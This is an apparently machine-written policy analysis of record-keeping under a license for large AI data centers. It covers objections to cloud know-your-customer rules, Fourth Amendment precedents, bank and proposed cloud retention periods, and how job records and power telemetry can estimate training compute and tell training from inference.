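Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that KYC rules are costly and do little to reduce abuse at scale. Identity checks rely on customers telling the truth, and the most capable foreign hackers often use stolen credentials that make them look like Americans. In 2023 intruders took an average of 62 minutes to spread from the first compromised machine to others on the same network, so records that investigators request weeks later would not stop an attack.

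Voci also rejected the comparison with banking. Banks in many countries follow common standards for verifying customers, but foreign cloud companies generally don't verify identity. An American rule requiring verification could therefore drive customers to foreign providers.

Both groups relied on a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives that advises the president. The report concluded that identity checks would be unlikely to reduce foreign abuse of American infrastructure. The committee also said it had not been briefed on any rigorous studies comparing the policy options. Its conclusion is therefore informed opinion from the industry that would bear the cost, though the Commerce Department had no better evidence for its position.

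The Chamber preferred "abuse deterrence programs," in which providers adopt agreed security practices and in return are exempt from the identity rules. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), also saw potential in this approach if the government specified minimum elements and gave firms time to set up their programs. The Chamber's list of good practices includes log management, so its members would still keep records of what happens on their machines. They object mainly to collecting identity documents for the government's use.

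### Harm to customers

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that law-abiding people have good reasons to withhold their names and addresses, including fear of theft and dislike of being watched. The danger is greater for people under repressive governments who depend on private file storage or services that hide their internet traffic. A provider might have to turn them away if they could not pass an identity check. Stored documents are also valuable to criminals, who could use stolen identities to pass the same checks.

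Civil-liberties groups focused on the information the government would receive. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) generally supported keeping foreign hackers off American infrastructure but objected to the mandatory reporting of subscriber information. The Global Network Initiative argued in *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* that reporting foreign AI developers would conflict with the Stored Communications Act of 1986. That law bars certain online services from giving customer information to the government without legal process, such as a subpoena. Congress could write an exception into a licensing law, but an agency could not create one by regulation.

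### How much of this applies to large AI data centers

A license for large AI data centers would avoid many of these problems, because it could apply only to the largest facilities and customers. It would not cover blogging platforms. Even at $1 per accelerator-hour, the start-up's month-long rental would cost $7.2 million, so a $4,500 review would add about 0.06 percent to that. Speed also matters less, because a large training run takes weeks.

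Other objections still apply. An operator may sell capacity to a reseller that keeps its customer list private, so the operator doesn't know who is using its machines. Very large training jobs leave traces in billing data and telemetry, so the coalition's further claim that providers can't tell when a customer is training an AI model is too strong for those jobs. But these records don't show what a model can do, which would have mattered under the Commerce proposal.

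Evidence is also lacking. Egan and Heim reasoned from banks' experience and had no comparable AI scheme to measure. A government could respond by setting an end date for the record-keeping duty and counting how many investigations the records helped.

### From bank records to phone locations

In the United States, critics of mandatory files can also appeal to the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures.

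The government's best precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Bankers and civil libertarians had challenged the Bank Secrecy Act, which made banks keep identity records and copies of customers' checks. The Supreme Court upheld the duty, reasoning that keeping a record is not a search when officials can obtain it only through legal process. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that a bank that copied its customers' checks on the government's orders had already seized them, even before handing them over.

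Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips, because the customer had voluntarily given that information to the bank. In 1979 it applied the same reasoning to dialed telephone numbers. Under *Shultz* and this "third-party doctrine," the government can order a company to create a file, and the customer may have no constitutional ground to object when officials collect it. Congress gave bank customers some protection by statute in 1978.

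The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that police generally need a warrant to obtain a phone company's records of which cell towers a suspect's phone connected to, if the records cover a week or more. These records reveal much more about a person than canceled checks do, and people can hardly avoid creating them because modern life requires a phone.

The U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. Police investigating a robbery had obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that were within 150 meters of a credit union. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 meters. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that users had chosen to turn the service on. Six justices rejected its position,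 five of them in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan. The Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

The most important passage for data centers compares location records with emails, documents and photographs. Kagan wrote that a user reasonably regards such material as their own even when it is on Google's servers. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result through property law, noting that Google's contract described the data as the user's information and let the user edit, export or delete it. Contracts that leave customers in control of their code and models would support a similar argument.

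The ruling did not overturn *Miller*. Kagan repeated in her opinion that phone locations differ in kind from bank records and dialed numbers. A company that negotiates for 10,000 accelerators also has much more choice than someone setting up a phone. State courts still apply the older doctrine. William Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points to *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

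### Lu's argument about computing records

Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, applies pre-*Chatrie* case law to monitoring AI developers. Lu distinguishes usage figures, such as the amount of computing a customer bought, from content, such as training data and models. Operators record usage figures for their own business, much as telephone companies recorded dialed numbers, so the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect them. It probably does protect encrypted content. Customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google can take deliberate steps to keep the operator out by holding their own encryption keys or buying "confidential computing," in which the hardware hides data from the operator even while the chips process it.

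The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption does not create a right to privacy, because it resembles writing in code or in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment did not traditionally protect. Lu replies that a translator can learn a language but can't guess a modern encryption key. *Chatrie* strengthens Lu's argument, because it protected data that Google could read. But the case concerned individuals and their phones, and the Court has not decided how far the same reasoning covers a company's training data.

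The argument also depends on who does the searching. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so an operator may search a customer's files for its own reasons without violating it. If the government orders the search, however, the operator may become a government agent subject to the amendment. Federal law requires online platforms to report images of child sexual abuse that they find but does not require them to look, so several appeals courts have treated platforms that search voluntarily as private actors. By the same reasoning, Lu expects that a rule could require operators to report dangerous training runs they already know about, but that an order to search customers' data for such runs would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

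Operators could also bring their own First Amendment claim, since the amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose facts that are undisputed and not unduly burdensome to report. The date and size of a training run should meet that standard, but an operator's opinion on whether a model could help hackers might not.

Lu goes further and argues that an order to write decryption software would probably be unconstitutional, because courts have sometimes treated code as speech and the order would force the operator to contradict its privacy promises. This is the least settled part of the argument. Apple made a similar claim in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts resolved the question. Some scholars also argue that code written only to perform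 a function is not protected speech.

Most proposals for AI data centers would not require decryption. Bank-style files leave out the customer's code and data, and in Shavit's scheme the developer supplies its own transcript. Storing all of a data center's outside traffic, as Cankaya and colleagues propose, is more problematic because it could capture users' requests.

### What a license would change

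Supporters of record-keeping can reply that a closely regulated business has less protection from inspection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made vehicle dismantlers keep records of the cars and parts they held and let police inspect them without a warrant. Such inspections are allowed only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry, the inspections are necessary, and the law limits when and what officials may inspect. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, cited *Burger* as an example of the Court's earlier restraint in extending privacy rights.

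A license alone does not make a business closely regulated. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned an ordinance that required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to police on demand. The Court held that hotels were not closely regulated, even though they needed licenses. It listed only four industries it had recognized as closely regulated: liquor, firearms, mining and vehicle dismantling. It also observed that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public. A legislature could say that large AI data centers do pose such a risk, but no Supreme Court ruling settles whether that would make them closely regulated.

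The Court struck down the inspection provision because a hotel owner who refused a demand could be arrested on the spot, before a neutral decision-maker could review the demand. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the records, and that duty survived. An AI licensing law could avoid this defect by letting an operator contest a written demand before any penalty applied. The operator might alter its files in the meantime, but *Patel* allows officers who suspect tampering to guard the records until a hearing. A tamper-evident log would give similar protection if the authority already held the log's latest hash.

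The reply is strongest for records about the operator's own business, such as chip inventories, staff access logs and electricity use. It also works well for usage totals, because a reader can learn very little about a customer's data from a figure such as 7.2 million accelerator-hours.

The closely regulated industry cases reduce the operator's protection against warrantless inspection, but they give much weaker support for inspecting customers' content. Customers do not enter a regulated trade merely by storing files in a data center. The data center holds their work, whereas a vehicle dismantler's records list the dismantler's own stock.

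Usage records can also reveal more as they become more detailed. Lower courts have generally found no privacy right in a network address, but a long series of addresses with access times, which SB 1047 would have required operators to keep, could show where and when a company's engineers worked. In *Chatrie*, the justices refused to treat a short extract as harmless when officials could choose it from a complete database. It is uncertain whether judges would apply that reasoning to a business customer's login records.

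Keeping only totals also has a drawback. Lu acknowledges that monitoring becomes less useful as regulators receive less information, because the figures easiest to collect may be poor measures of the risk.

### Questions on which the three views part

- **Retention period:** Should operators keep customer files for a fixed number of years, only until an inspection ends, or only while they need them for billing and security?
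- **Job records:** Do scheduler entries and telemetry show enough about a workload to justify keeping them?
- **Chip inventories:** How much could an authority learn by tracking the hardware, which requires no file on customers?
- **Request content:** Should a license ever require operators to keep what users ask a model, or is usage metadata enough?
- **Proof:** Is an ordinary audit sufficient, or does the authority need append-only logs and attestation, and should the law name the technology?
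- **Custody:** Who should hold the records, and what must an official show before opening them?
- **Location:** Which government may demand records from a data center abroad?

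## How long to keep customer files: the bank rules and the proposed cloud rule

Customer files have more legal precedent than any other record a license might cover. American banks have kept them under the Bank Secrecy Act for about half a century, and the Commerce Department borrowed heavily from the bank rules in its 2024 proposal for cloud companies. Banks must keep most records for five years, while cloud companies would have had to keep theirs for two. When the period starts matters as much as how long it lasts, because a five-year period that begins when a bank writes a note can end long before a two-year period that begins when the customer leaves.

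### What a bank keeps

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank must normally obtain a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, along with a date of birth if the customer is a person. Americans give a taxpayer number, and foreigners can give the number of a passport or another official document. The bank then has a reasonable time to verify the details. It can check documents, such as a driver's license or a company's articles of incorporation, or compare the customer's answers with a public database. The checks must give the bank a reasonable belief, though not necessarily certainty, that it knows who the customer is.

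The bank must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes, but it must keep its verification notes for only five years after writing them. These notes cover the documents it relied on, the checks it made and how it resolved any discrepancy. Suppose a company opened an account in 2015 and closed it in 2026. The bank must keep the company's name, address and tax number until 2031, but it could have thrown away the verification notes in 2020, while the company was still a customer. An investigator in 2028 might find the company's name on file but no record of how the bank confirmed it.

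A bank's notes on an identity document need only give its type, number, place of issue and dates, so the bank does not have to keep a scan of a customer's passport. If a customer is a company, the Code of Federal Regulations also requires the bank's anti-money-laundering program to maintain information on the company's beneficial owners.

Banks keep separate records of payments. For most transfers of $3,000 or more, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Records Required To Be Maintained By Banks* requires the sender's bank to record the sender's name and address, the amount, the date, any instructions and the recipient's bank. If the payment order includes the recipient's name and account number, the bank keeps those too. The recipient's bank keeps a copy of the order. Each bank must be able to find these records by its customer's name and, for an established customer with an account, by account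 number. Banks also keep account statements and records of transfers abroad of more than $10,000.

These payment records fall under a general rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nature of records and retention period*, which sets a five-year retention period with no stated starting event. The period presumably starts when the bank makes the record. Banks can use records they already produce in the ordinary course of business and have to create a new one only where none exists. They must store all records so that they can retrieve them within a reasonable time, allowing for the records' age. A bank can therefore put old files in cheap storage, provided it can still find them.

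*Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a bank to report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no lawful purpose. The bank must send the report to the Treasury within 30 days of detecting the facts, or within 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It must keep a copy and the supporting documents for five years from the filing date, which can mean keeping an older record for longer. For example, if a bank made a transfer record in 2022 and attached it to a report in 2026, it must keep the record until 2031 instead of 2027.

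Investigators and bank examiners can obtain the supporting documents on request, and the bank may not tell the customer that a report exists. Similar rules apply to reports of large cash transactions, which don't require suspicion. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Filing of reports* requires a bank to file these reports within 15 days and keep copies for five years from the date of the report.

### What the Commerce Department proposed for cloud companies

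The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, set out the proposed cloud rule in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It was concerned about foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can get a court order. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not know who their customers are.

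Unlike a bank, a cloud company would not have to collect a foreign customer's national identification number, because BIS concluded from public comments that verifying these numbers would be too burdensome. BIS added some items that banks do not have to collect, namely the means and source of payment, an email address, a telephone number and the places from which the customer would use the service. The company would also record the network addresses from which the customer reached or administered the account, with the date and time of each access. For a corporate customer, it would identify the beneficial owners, defined as in Egan and Heim's scheme.

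The company would have to verify all this before opening the account, but a bank may finish afterwards. The company's written procedures would set out when to refuse a customer it could not verify, when to allow restricted use during further checks, and when to close the account. If the customer and all its owners turned out to be American, the rule would not apply to the account.

The company would have to keep the file for at least two years after the account was closed or last accessed. BIS explained that investigators might need the file if an account came under suspicion, but did not explain why two years would be long enough. The wording leaves unclear which event starts the two-year period when both have occurred. An account can sit idle for two years without being closed, and on one reading the company could then delete the file of a customer who could still log in. BIS raised part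 of this problem when it asked the public whether such a customer should have to supply its details again.

The same file includes the list of network addresses. If a company rented machines for six years, the operator would accumulate six years of access times and then keep them for two more years. BIS limited the list to accesses that help verify who controls the account, but nearly every login could meet that test.

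### Resellers and training runs

American resellers would count as cloud companies and have the same duties. An American supplier would have to make sure that any foreign reseller followed a written Customer Identification Program, and send BIS a copy of that program within ten days of a request. If the supplier knew that the reseller had not fixed a failing, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The reseller would keep the customer files, so BIS could quickly learn how the reseller was supposed to check its customers but would need another way to find out a particular customer's name.

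The proposed rule would separately require a cloud company to report to BIS within 15 days if it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. BIS planned to define such models by technical conditions that it would publish and update. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a company could not avoid the duty by ignoring evidence. Foreign resellers would report through their American suppliers.

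Each report would identify the customer and its owners and estimate the number of operations in the training run. It would also give the expected start and end dates, the accelerator model, the customer's protections for the trained weights, and any serious security incidents in the past four years. The proposal set no retention period for the company's copy of the report, but BIS would have its own copy, which could outlast the customer file.

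A company with an approved program to deter abuse, the alternative that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) preferred, would be exempt from the identity rules but not from the training reports. It would have to tell BIS about a large foreign training run, but this rule would not require it to keep an identity file on the customer afterwards.

### Where the proposal stands

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The rule appears to have remained a proposal. In June 2026, the sponsors of the Cloud Security Act still considered the rental gap open.

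Part of the proposal's legal basis survives. The proposal depended on a national emergency that President Obama declared over cyberattacks in 2015. The Federal Register notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended that emergency in March 2026. The customer identification rules rest on an executive order of January 2021, while the training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which has been revoked. In 2024, the Chamber of Commerce asked BIS to split the two sets of rules. If the department revived the proposal now, the customer identification rules would be easier to defend than the others.

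In November 2026 the government turned to export licensing to address the rental problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export advanced chips to overseas data centers that will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. An overseas data center that starts providing this service after receiving the chips also needs a license, and a data center that was already providing it has 90 days to get one. To comply, chip exporters and data centers must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from those countries.

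Unlike the 2024 proposal, this rule has legal force, but it applies more narrowly, to chips abroad and customers with ties to particular countries. It does not cover an American or European start-up that rents 10,000 accelerators in Texas.

### The periods side by side

| Record | Minimum period | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Bank customer's identifying details | 5 years | Closing of the account |
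| Bank's notes on verification | 5 years | Making of the record |
| Bank transfers and statements | 5 years | No event stated |
| Suspicious-activity reports and supporting documents | 5 years | Filing of the report |
| Large cash transaction reports | 5 years | Date of the report |
| Cloud customer file (2024 proposal) | 2 years | Closing of the account or last access |
| Export-control records | 5 years | Export or end of the transaction |
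| Sanctions records | 10 years since March 2025 | The transaction |

The periods in the export and sanctions rows are the ones lawyers usually cite. An operator should check the export figure against the current text, because the November 2026 rule also amended Part 762 of the export regulations, which covers record-keeping.

These are all minimum periods, so a company may keep its files longer unless a privacy law forbids it. The regulatory changes of 2025 and early 2026 did not change the bank periods, and the identification rule in force in July 2026 still required five years of retention.

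### How a government chooses a period

One guide to how long companies should keep files is the limitation period, the time within which the government must bring a case. If companies may destroy the evidence sooner, the government may be unable to prove a case it still has time to bring. Most federal civil penalties have a five-year limit, which matches the bank rules. In 2024 Congress doubled the limit for cases under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions, from five years to ten. The Treasury then doubled the retention period for sanctions records to match.

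The 2024 cloud proposal relied on the same act for its penalties. Suppose an operator failed to verify a foreign customer, which used its account for two months and then closed it. The operator could delete the file two years later, 26 months after the violation. The government would still have almost eight years to bring a case, but without the central document. Keeping files for two years might be enough for a fast-moving investigation of a hacker, but it is too short for a penalty case brought near the government's deadline.

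A fixed retention period also needs a way to pause. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Records to be made and retained by persons having financial interests* requires people with foreign bank accounts to keep records of them for five years. The 2014 edition's *Nature of records and retention period* excludes from that count the time between an indictment for filing a false tax return, or for failing to file one, and the end of the criminal case. A licensing authority could adopt a similar rule, so that written notice of an investigation would stop the operator from deleting the relevant files.

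The second consideration is how long harms take to surface. Nobody has a good distribution of these delays for AI, but a simple model shows why the assumption matters. Suppose that half of all harms come to light within *m* years of the account's closing, half of the remainder in the next *m* years, and so on. A file kept for *t* years is then still available for a share of cases equal to

1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

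If *m* is two years, a two-year retention period covers 50 percent of cases, a five-year period 82 percent and a ten-year period 97 percent. If *m* is five years, the figures fall to 24, 50 and 75 percent. Extending the period from two years to five adds about twice as much coverage as extending it from five to ten if *m* is two years, but about the same amount if *m* is five.

Some AI harms would probably surface slowly. A hacker's server does its damage while the account is open, so the retention period can reasonably start at the date of last access, but a trained model can leave the data center and remain in use for years. SB 1047 addressed this for developers by requiring them to keep safety documents for a period tied to how long the model remained available. An operator that only rented out the machines may never learn when the customer withdrew the model, so its retention period needs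 to start from an event it can observe.

A government has to weigh these benefits against storage and the risk of a leak. Storage hardly matters for customer files. If each file took up 100 megabytes, a generous allowance for company documents and identity records, 1,000 customers would need 100 gigabytes, less than a typical laptop holds. One month of the start-up's hourly checkpoints would take up 36,000 times as much.

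The longer an operator keeps a file, the greater the risk that it leaks. If an operator has a 1 percent chance of a serious breach each year, the risk is about 2 percent over two years, 5 percent over five and 10 percent over ten. The real yearly chance is unknown, but any small, steady risk builds up in the same way. Few of the files would concern private customers, but the files would still include the home addresses and document numbers of directors and owners.

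An operator can reduce this risk without shortening the retention period for the whole file, because the papers that are most dangerous to keep are often the least useful to an investigator five years later. Once the operator has verified an owner's passport, it could delete the scan and keep a description, as the bank rules allow. It could keep the names of the company and its owners, and the result of the checks, for longer.

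### A closed account and a late discovery

Suppose the start-up opens its account on February 1, 2027, trains its model in March and closes the account on March 31. Three years later, on March 31, 2030, investigators link the model to a serious accident and want to know who trained it.

Under the bank rules' retention periods, the operator would still have the file. It would have to keep the start-up's identifying details until March 31, 2032, and its own verification notes until about February 1 of that year. But if the start-up had been a customer since 2023, the operator could have discarded the original notes in 2028. SB 1047's seven-year period would also have been long enough, counted from any plausible starting date.

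Under the 2024 proposal, the operator could have deleted the file on March 31, 2029, a year too early. If the start-up was American, the operator would never have had to keep a file at all. If it was foreign and its model met the technical conditions, BIS might still have the training report, with the customer's name, its owners and the estimated size of the run, which would have made up for the short retention period. But BIS would have no such report for a model that fell below the reporting conditions and later turned out to be dangerous.

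The retention periods under the export and sanctions rules would not have expired, but those rules cover only certain transactions. An ordinary domestic rental might not require any record under either.

Under current law, bank records would be the best remaining source. The start-up's payment of about $7.2 million was far above the $3,000 threshold for transfer records, so if it paid by bank transfer, its bank and the operator's bank would both have to keep a record until about 2032. Investigators who knew which data center had trained the model could ask the operator's bank for records of large payments received in early 2027 and trace them back to the start-up. They would learn who paid, how much and when, but not what the machines did. If the start-up had paid through a reseller, the records would lead investigators to the reseller first.

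Customers have some control over these dates. A firm can start the two-year retention period immediately by closing its account the day after training ends, or delay it by continuing to use the account for small jobs. Customers with the most to hide are likely to leave promptly. A longer retention period would reduce the advantage of doing so, as would letting the authority order an operator to keep a departing customer's file when the departure looks suspicious.

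### Whether the files are worth what they cost

Spending totals are a poor measure of the value of bank records. The estimate that Egan and Heim cite covers all financial-crime compliance, including screening customers and monitoring for suspicious payments. It does not separately give the cost of keeping a file for a fifth year, which is probably small once a bank has built the system. It also does not measure how many investigations the files helped.

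BIS estimated that the cloud proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million in total, with one-time costs spread over ten years. The upper figure is more than 600 times the lower one, mainly because BIS did not know how many firms the rule would cover. It counted 25 core providers for the low estimate and added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in a census category for the high one, though it thought most of them did not resell cloud services. The average cost per firm is about $11,000 at the low end and $93,000 at the high end.

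BIS had no comparable figure for the benefits. It argued that attacks on American networks were costly and becoming more frequent, but acknowledged that it could not count those that used rented cloud servers or put a monetary value on the rule. The argument is plausible, but the high cost of attacks does not show that keeping customer files would prevent them.

A government needs to know how often a file changed the course of an investigation, which is hard to count even for bank files. The number of suspicious-activity reports measures how much banks send, and they have reason to send too much if regulators punish them only for missing something. The share of files that investigators open is a better measure, but it misses any deterrent effect the files have on people who would otherwise use the bank, and it may include files that only confirm what investigators already knew.

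Enforcement also affects the value of any record. Banks neglected their reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act until regulators began to fine them, so the Act's early years are weak evidence of what well-kept files can achieve. Regulators now examine banks regularly for compliance. The cloud proposal would have required companies to certify their programs to BIS every year and count the customers they could not verify, and it would have let BIS request an audit.

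The maximum civil penalty under the proposed rule would have been the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For the start-up's $7.2 million rental, the maximum would have been $14.4 million, more than SB 1047's $10 million cap.

### What carries over to large compute operators

Keeping customer files would cost compute operators less than it costs banks. BIS observed that four large providers dominated the cloud market, and it estimated that an employee would need 20 minutes on average to identify a customer, verify it and make the record. Properly investigating a large company's owners would take much longer, but a license for the biggest facilities would involve few such customers. Even $93,000, the higher of BIS's averages, is about 1.3 percent of the start-up's bill for one month. Examiners could visit every licensed operator, and do so more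 thoroughly than any bank regulator could visit thousands of banks.

Several details of the bank rules would be easy to apply to data center operators. Operators could use ordinary business records and keep descriptions of identity documents instead of copies. Banks must also be able to find a transfer by name or account number. A similar requirement is worth adopting for operators, who would link each customer's name to its account, its orders and the machines it rented.

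The separate retention period for verification notes is poorly suited to large AI data centers. Banks have millions of customers, so deleting old notes on current customers saves space and reduces the damage from a leak. There are very few large AI developers, and they may rent from the same operator for a decade. The operator could keep the latest verification notes until five years after the account closes, at almost no extra cost. It would also need a dated history of the owners, because ownership changes as developers raise money, and investigators might need to know who controlled the company during the training run as well as when it left.

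Operators may have difficulty checking the owners against government registries, as Egan and Heim suggest doing, because the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 from reporting their owners to a new federal registry. To verify who owns a domestic start-up, an operator would have to rely more on the company's own documents and on what its bank or investors could confirm.

A bank transfer also leaves records at two banks, so neither can easily invent or hide a payment without contradicting the other. Computing lacks this safeguard because a training job leaves technical records mainly at one operator, and the customer's payment records can confirm only the bill. Since the market has only a few operators, losing or altering one firm's files could also remove a large share of all the evidence.

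The bank rules fit worst when an operator trains its own models, because there is no account to close. A rule that counts the retention period from the date an account closes would set no end date, or might be read as requiring no file. A licensing authority would need to count from something else, such as the end of a training run. It would also need to ask for something closer to a job record than a customer file, showing which team ordered the work, who approved it and which machines they used.

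## What job records and telemetry show about a workload

An operator that can't read a customer's code can still record which machines a job used, for how long, and how heavily. Heim and colleagues argue that these records show how much computing a workload consumed and whether it was training a model or running a finished one, without exposing anything confidential. Neither fact shows what the model can do. Operators can establish the amount of computing quite well from records they already keep for billing. Experiments in 2026 gave good support to the claim that operators can tell training from running a finished model, though mostly on single chips, small groups of chips or simulated data.

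### Counting the operations

Heim and colleagues call the first task compute accounting. The estimate is a simple product:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization,

where utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job actually achieves. Billing records give the number of chips and the time, and the chip inventory gives the model and therefore its peak speed. For a training run of 10^26 operations, on chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and 40 percent utilization, the machine time is

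10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 30,000 chips would take about 96 days.

The answer depends heavily on the last two factors. For the same 10^26 operations, Heim and colleagues estimated about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization, or 130 million chip-hours, nearly twice the earlier figure. Lower utilization explains only part of the difference. The rest comes from a lower peak speed, which their figures imply is about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip.

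Peak speed also depends on the number format, including how many bits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers but 624 trillion on 8-bit integers, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* An inspector who knows the chip-hours but not the format could therefore misjudge the number of operations by a factor of two. That error could determine whether a customer just below a legal threshold appears to have crossed it, though it would hardly matter for a customer at a tenth of the threshold.

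The standard utilization reading shows how much of the time a chip was busy, so it can be close to 100 percent while the chip does arithmetic at well under half its peak speed. More detailed counters exist, but Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that one monitoring method based on a profiling tool adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to a job's running time. Lighter software can report how active the chip's matrix-arithmetic units are, which is a reasonable substitute for the detailed counters. To decide which customers to examine more closely, an operator can skip the measurement and use the ceiling, which assumes 100 percent utilization in the fastest format.

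### From separate jobs to one model

A rule about a particular model needs a narrower figure than the customer's total, and ordinary scheduler logs rarely provide it.

*OmniPilot* (2026) describes an attempt to build a tool that advises users on running language models. The developers collected the scheduler's history of 500,000 jobs from all users of a shared cluster. It included utilization and how each job ended, but not the model, the number format or the amount of text processed. They could identify only 903 jobs as relevant language-model serving, and concluded that such records alone could not support a cluster-wide tool. For privacy reasons, they did not examine users' job scripts, which might have contained more detail.

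The log that Dean and Larsen propose for AI companies would contain much of what is missing. Besides the basic details, the entry for each research job would link to any jobs it started and to the AI agent, if any, that started it. Each inference entry would include the model's name and whether its output feeds into training. To add jobs up reliably, an inspector would also need to know which saved copy of the model each job started from and which copy it produced. A hash would be enough to identify each copy.

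Suppose a developer makes one model in four jobs and then offers it to the public:

| Job | Starts from | Chip-hours | Counts toward the model's training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. First training run, ended by a hardware failure | Nothing | 25 million | Yes |
| B. Restart of the run | Copy saved by A | 25 million | Yes |
| C. Generating practice answers | Copy saved by B | 15 million | Yes, because D learns from them |
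| D. Training on the practice answers | Copy saved by B | 6 million | Yes |
| E. Answering the public's requests | Copy saved by D | 30 million | No |

Jobs A to D total 71 million chip-hours. At 40 percent utilization throughout, that is just over 10^26 operations. If the log doesn't link C to D, the inspector will probably treat C as ordinary inference and arrive at 56 million chip-hours, or about 8 × 10^25 operations. The developer would then appear to be below the threshold.

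When a customer rents whole machines and runs its own scheduler, only the customer has these links, so a license condition would have to make the operator require customers, by contract, to declare them. Companies that train on their own machines have less excuse for not having them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing among activities, which would be hard to produce without labeling its jobs.

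### What real clusters log

Several operators have published cluster traces, which are copies of their job records, usually with the names masked. These traces give a better idea of normal practice than privacy policies do.

*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) studied a Japanese cluster of 100 nodes and 800 H100 chips while a single language-model project had exclusive use of it. Jobs on 17 or more nodes made up 3.3 percent of all jobs but used 73.3 percent of the chip time. An authority could therefore ask for the detailed fields only for large jobs and still cover most of the computing. But as the project moved from its first large training runs to refining the results, more of the chip time went to mid-sized jobs. If the authority ignored those, it would lose track of the model's later development. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere because they come from one project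 on a fairly small cluster.

A log published by the Chinese company Alibaba shows how records can connect a job to hardware. According to *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025), the log divides each job into tasks and each task into instances that run on particular machines. It covers 1.26 million machine-learning jobs over 69 days, or about 18,000 a day. If each job's entry took up a kilobyte, a year of entries would fill about 7 gigabytes, so an operator could keep them for decades at almost no cost. Alibaba masked the user and job names before publication. An inspector would need the real account names, or at least consistent codes for them, to add up one customer's jobs.

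Some job records are much more detailed. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) collected the code, logs and hardware measurements of 500 language-model training jobs on a 1,024-chip cluster. An inspector could learn a great deal about each model from this material, but a commercial customer would regard most of it as secret.

Job records also include failed jobs. On the cluster described in *OmniPilot*, 72 percent of jobs on one H100 launched successfully, compared with 38 percent of jobs on four. An inspector who counted the chips customers requested, without checking how each job ended, would overstate how much computing those customers used.

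### Telling training from inference

Heim and colleagues call the second task workload classification, which is possible because training and inference use the machines differently. When many chips train a model together, they calculate at high power, then exchange their results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Each cycle includes a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing an answer. Inference has no backward pass, and its power draw has no steady rhythm because users' requests arrive irregularly. Machines in a training run also send a lot of data to one another in regular patterns and little over the internet, whereas a public chatbot has to send its answers to users over the internet.

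Three experiments in 2026 tested how well these differences can be detected at different distances from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine chip models, about 117 chip-hours, and trained a standard machine-learning classifier on the results. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the one-second rhythm in the electricity supply of a whole facility. They had no measurements from a real facility,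 so they used simulated data.

| Experiment | Length of observation | Result on undisguised work |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 30 seconds | 98.2% accuracy, training against everything else (disguised runs included) |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 5 seconds | 97% accuracy, training against inference against non-AI work |
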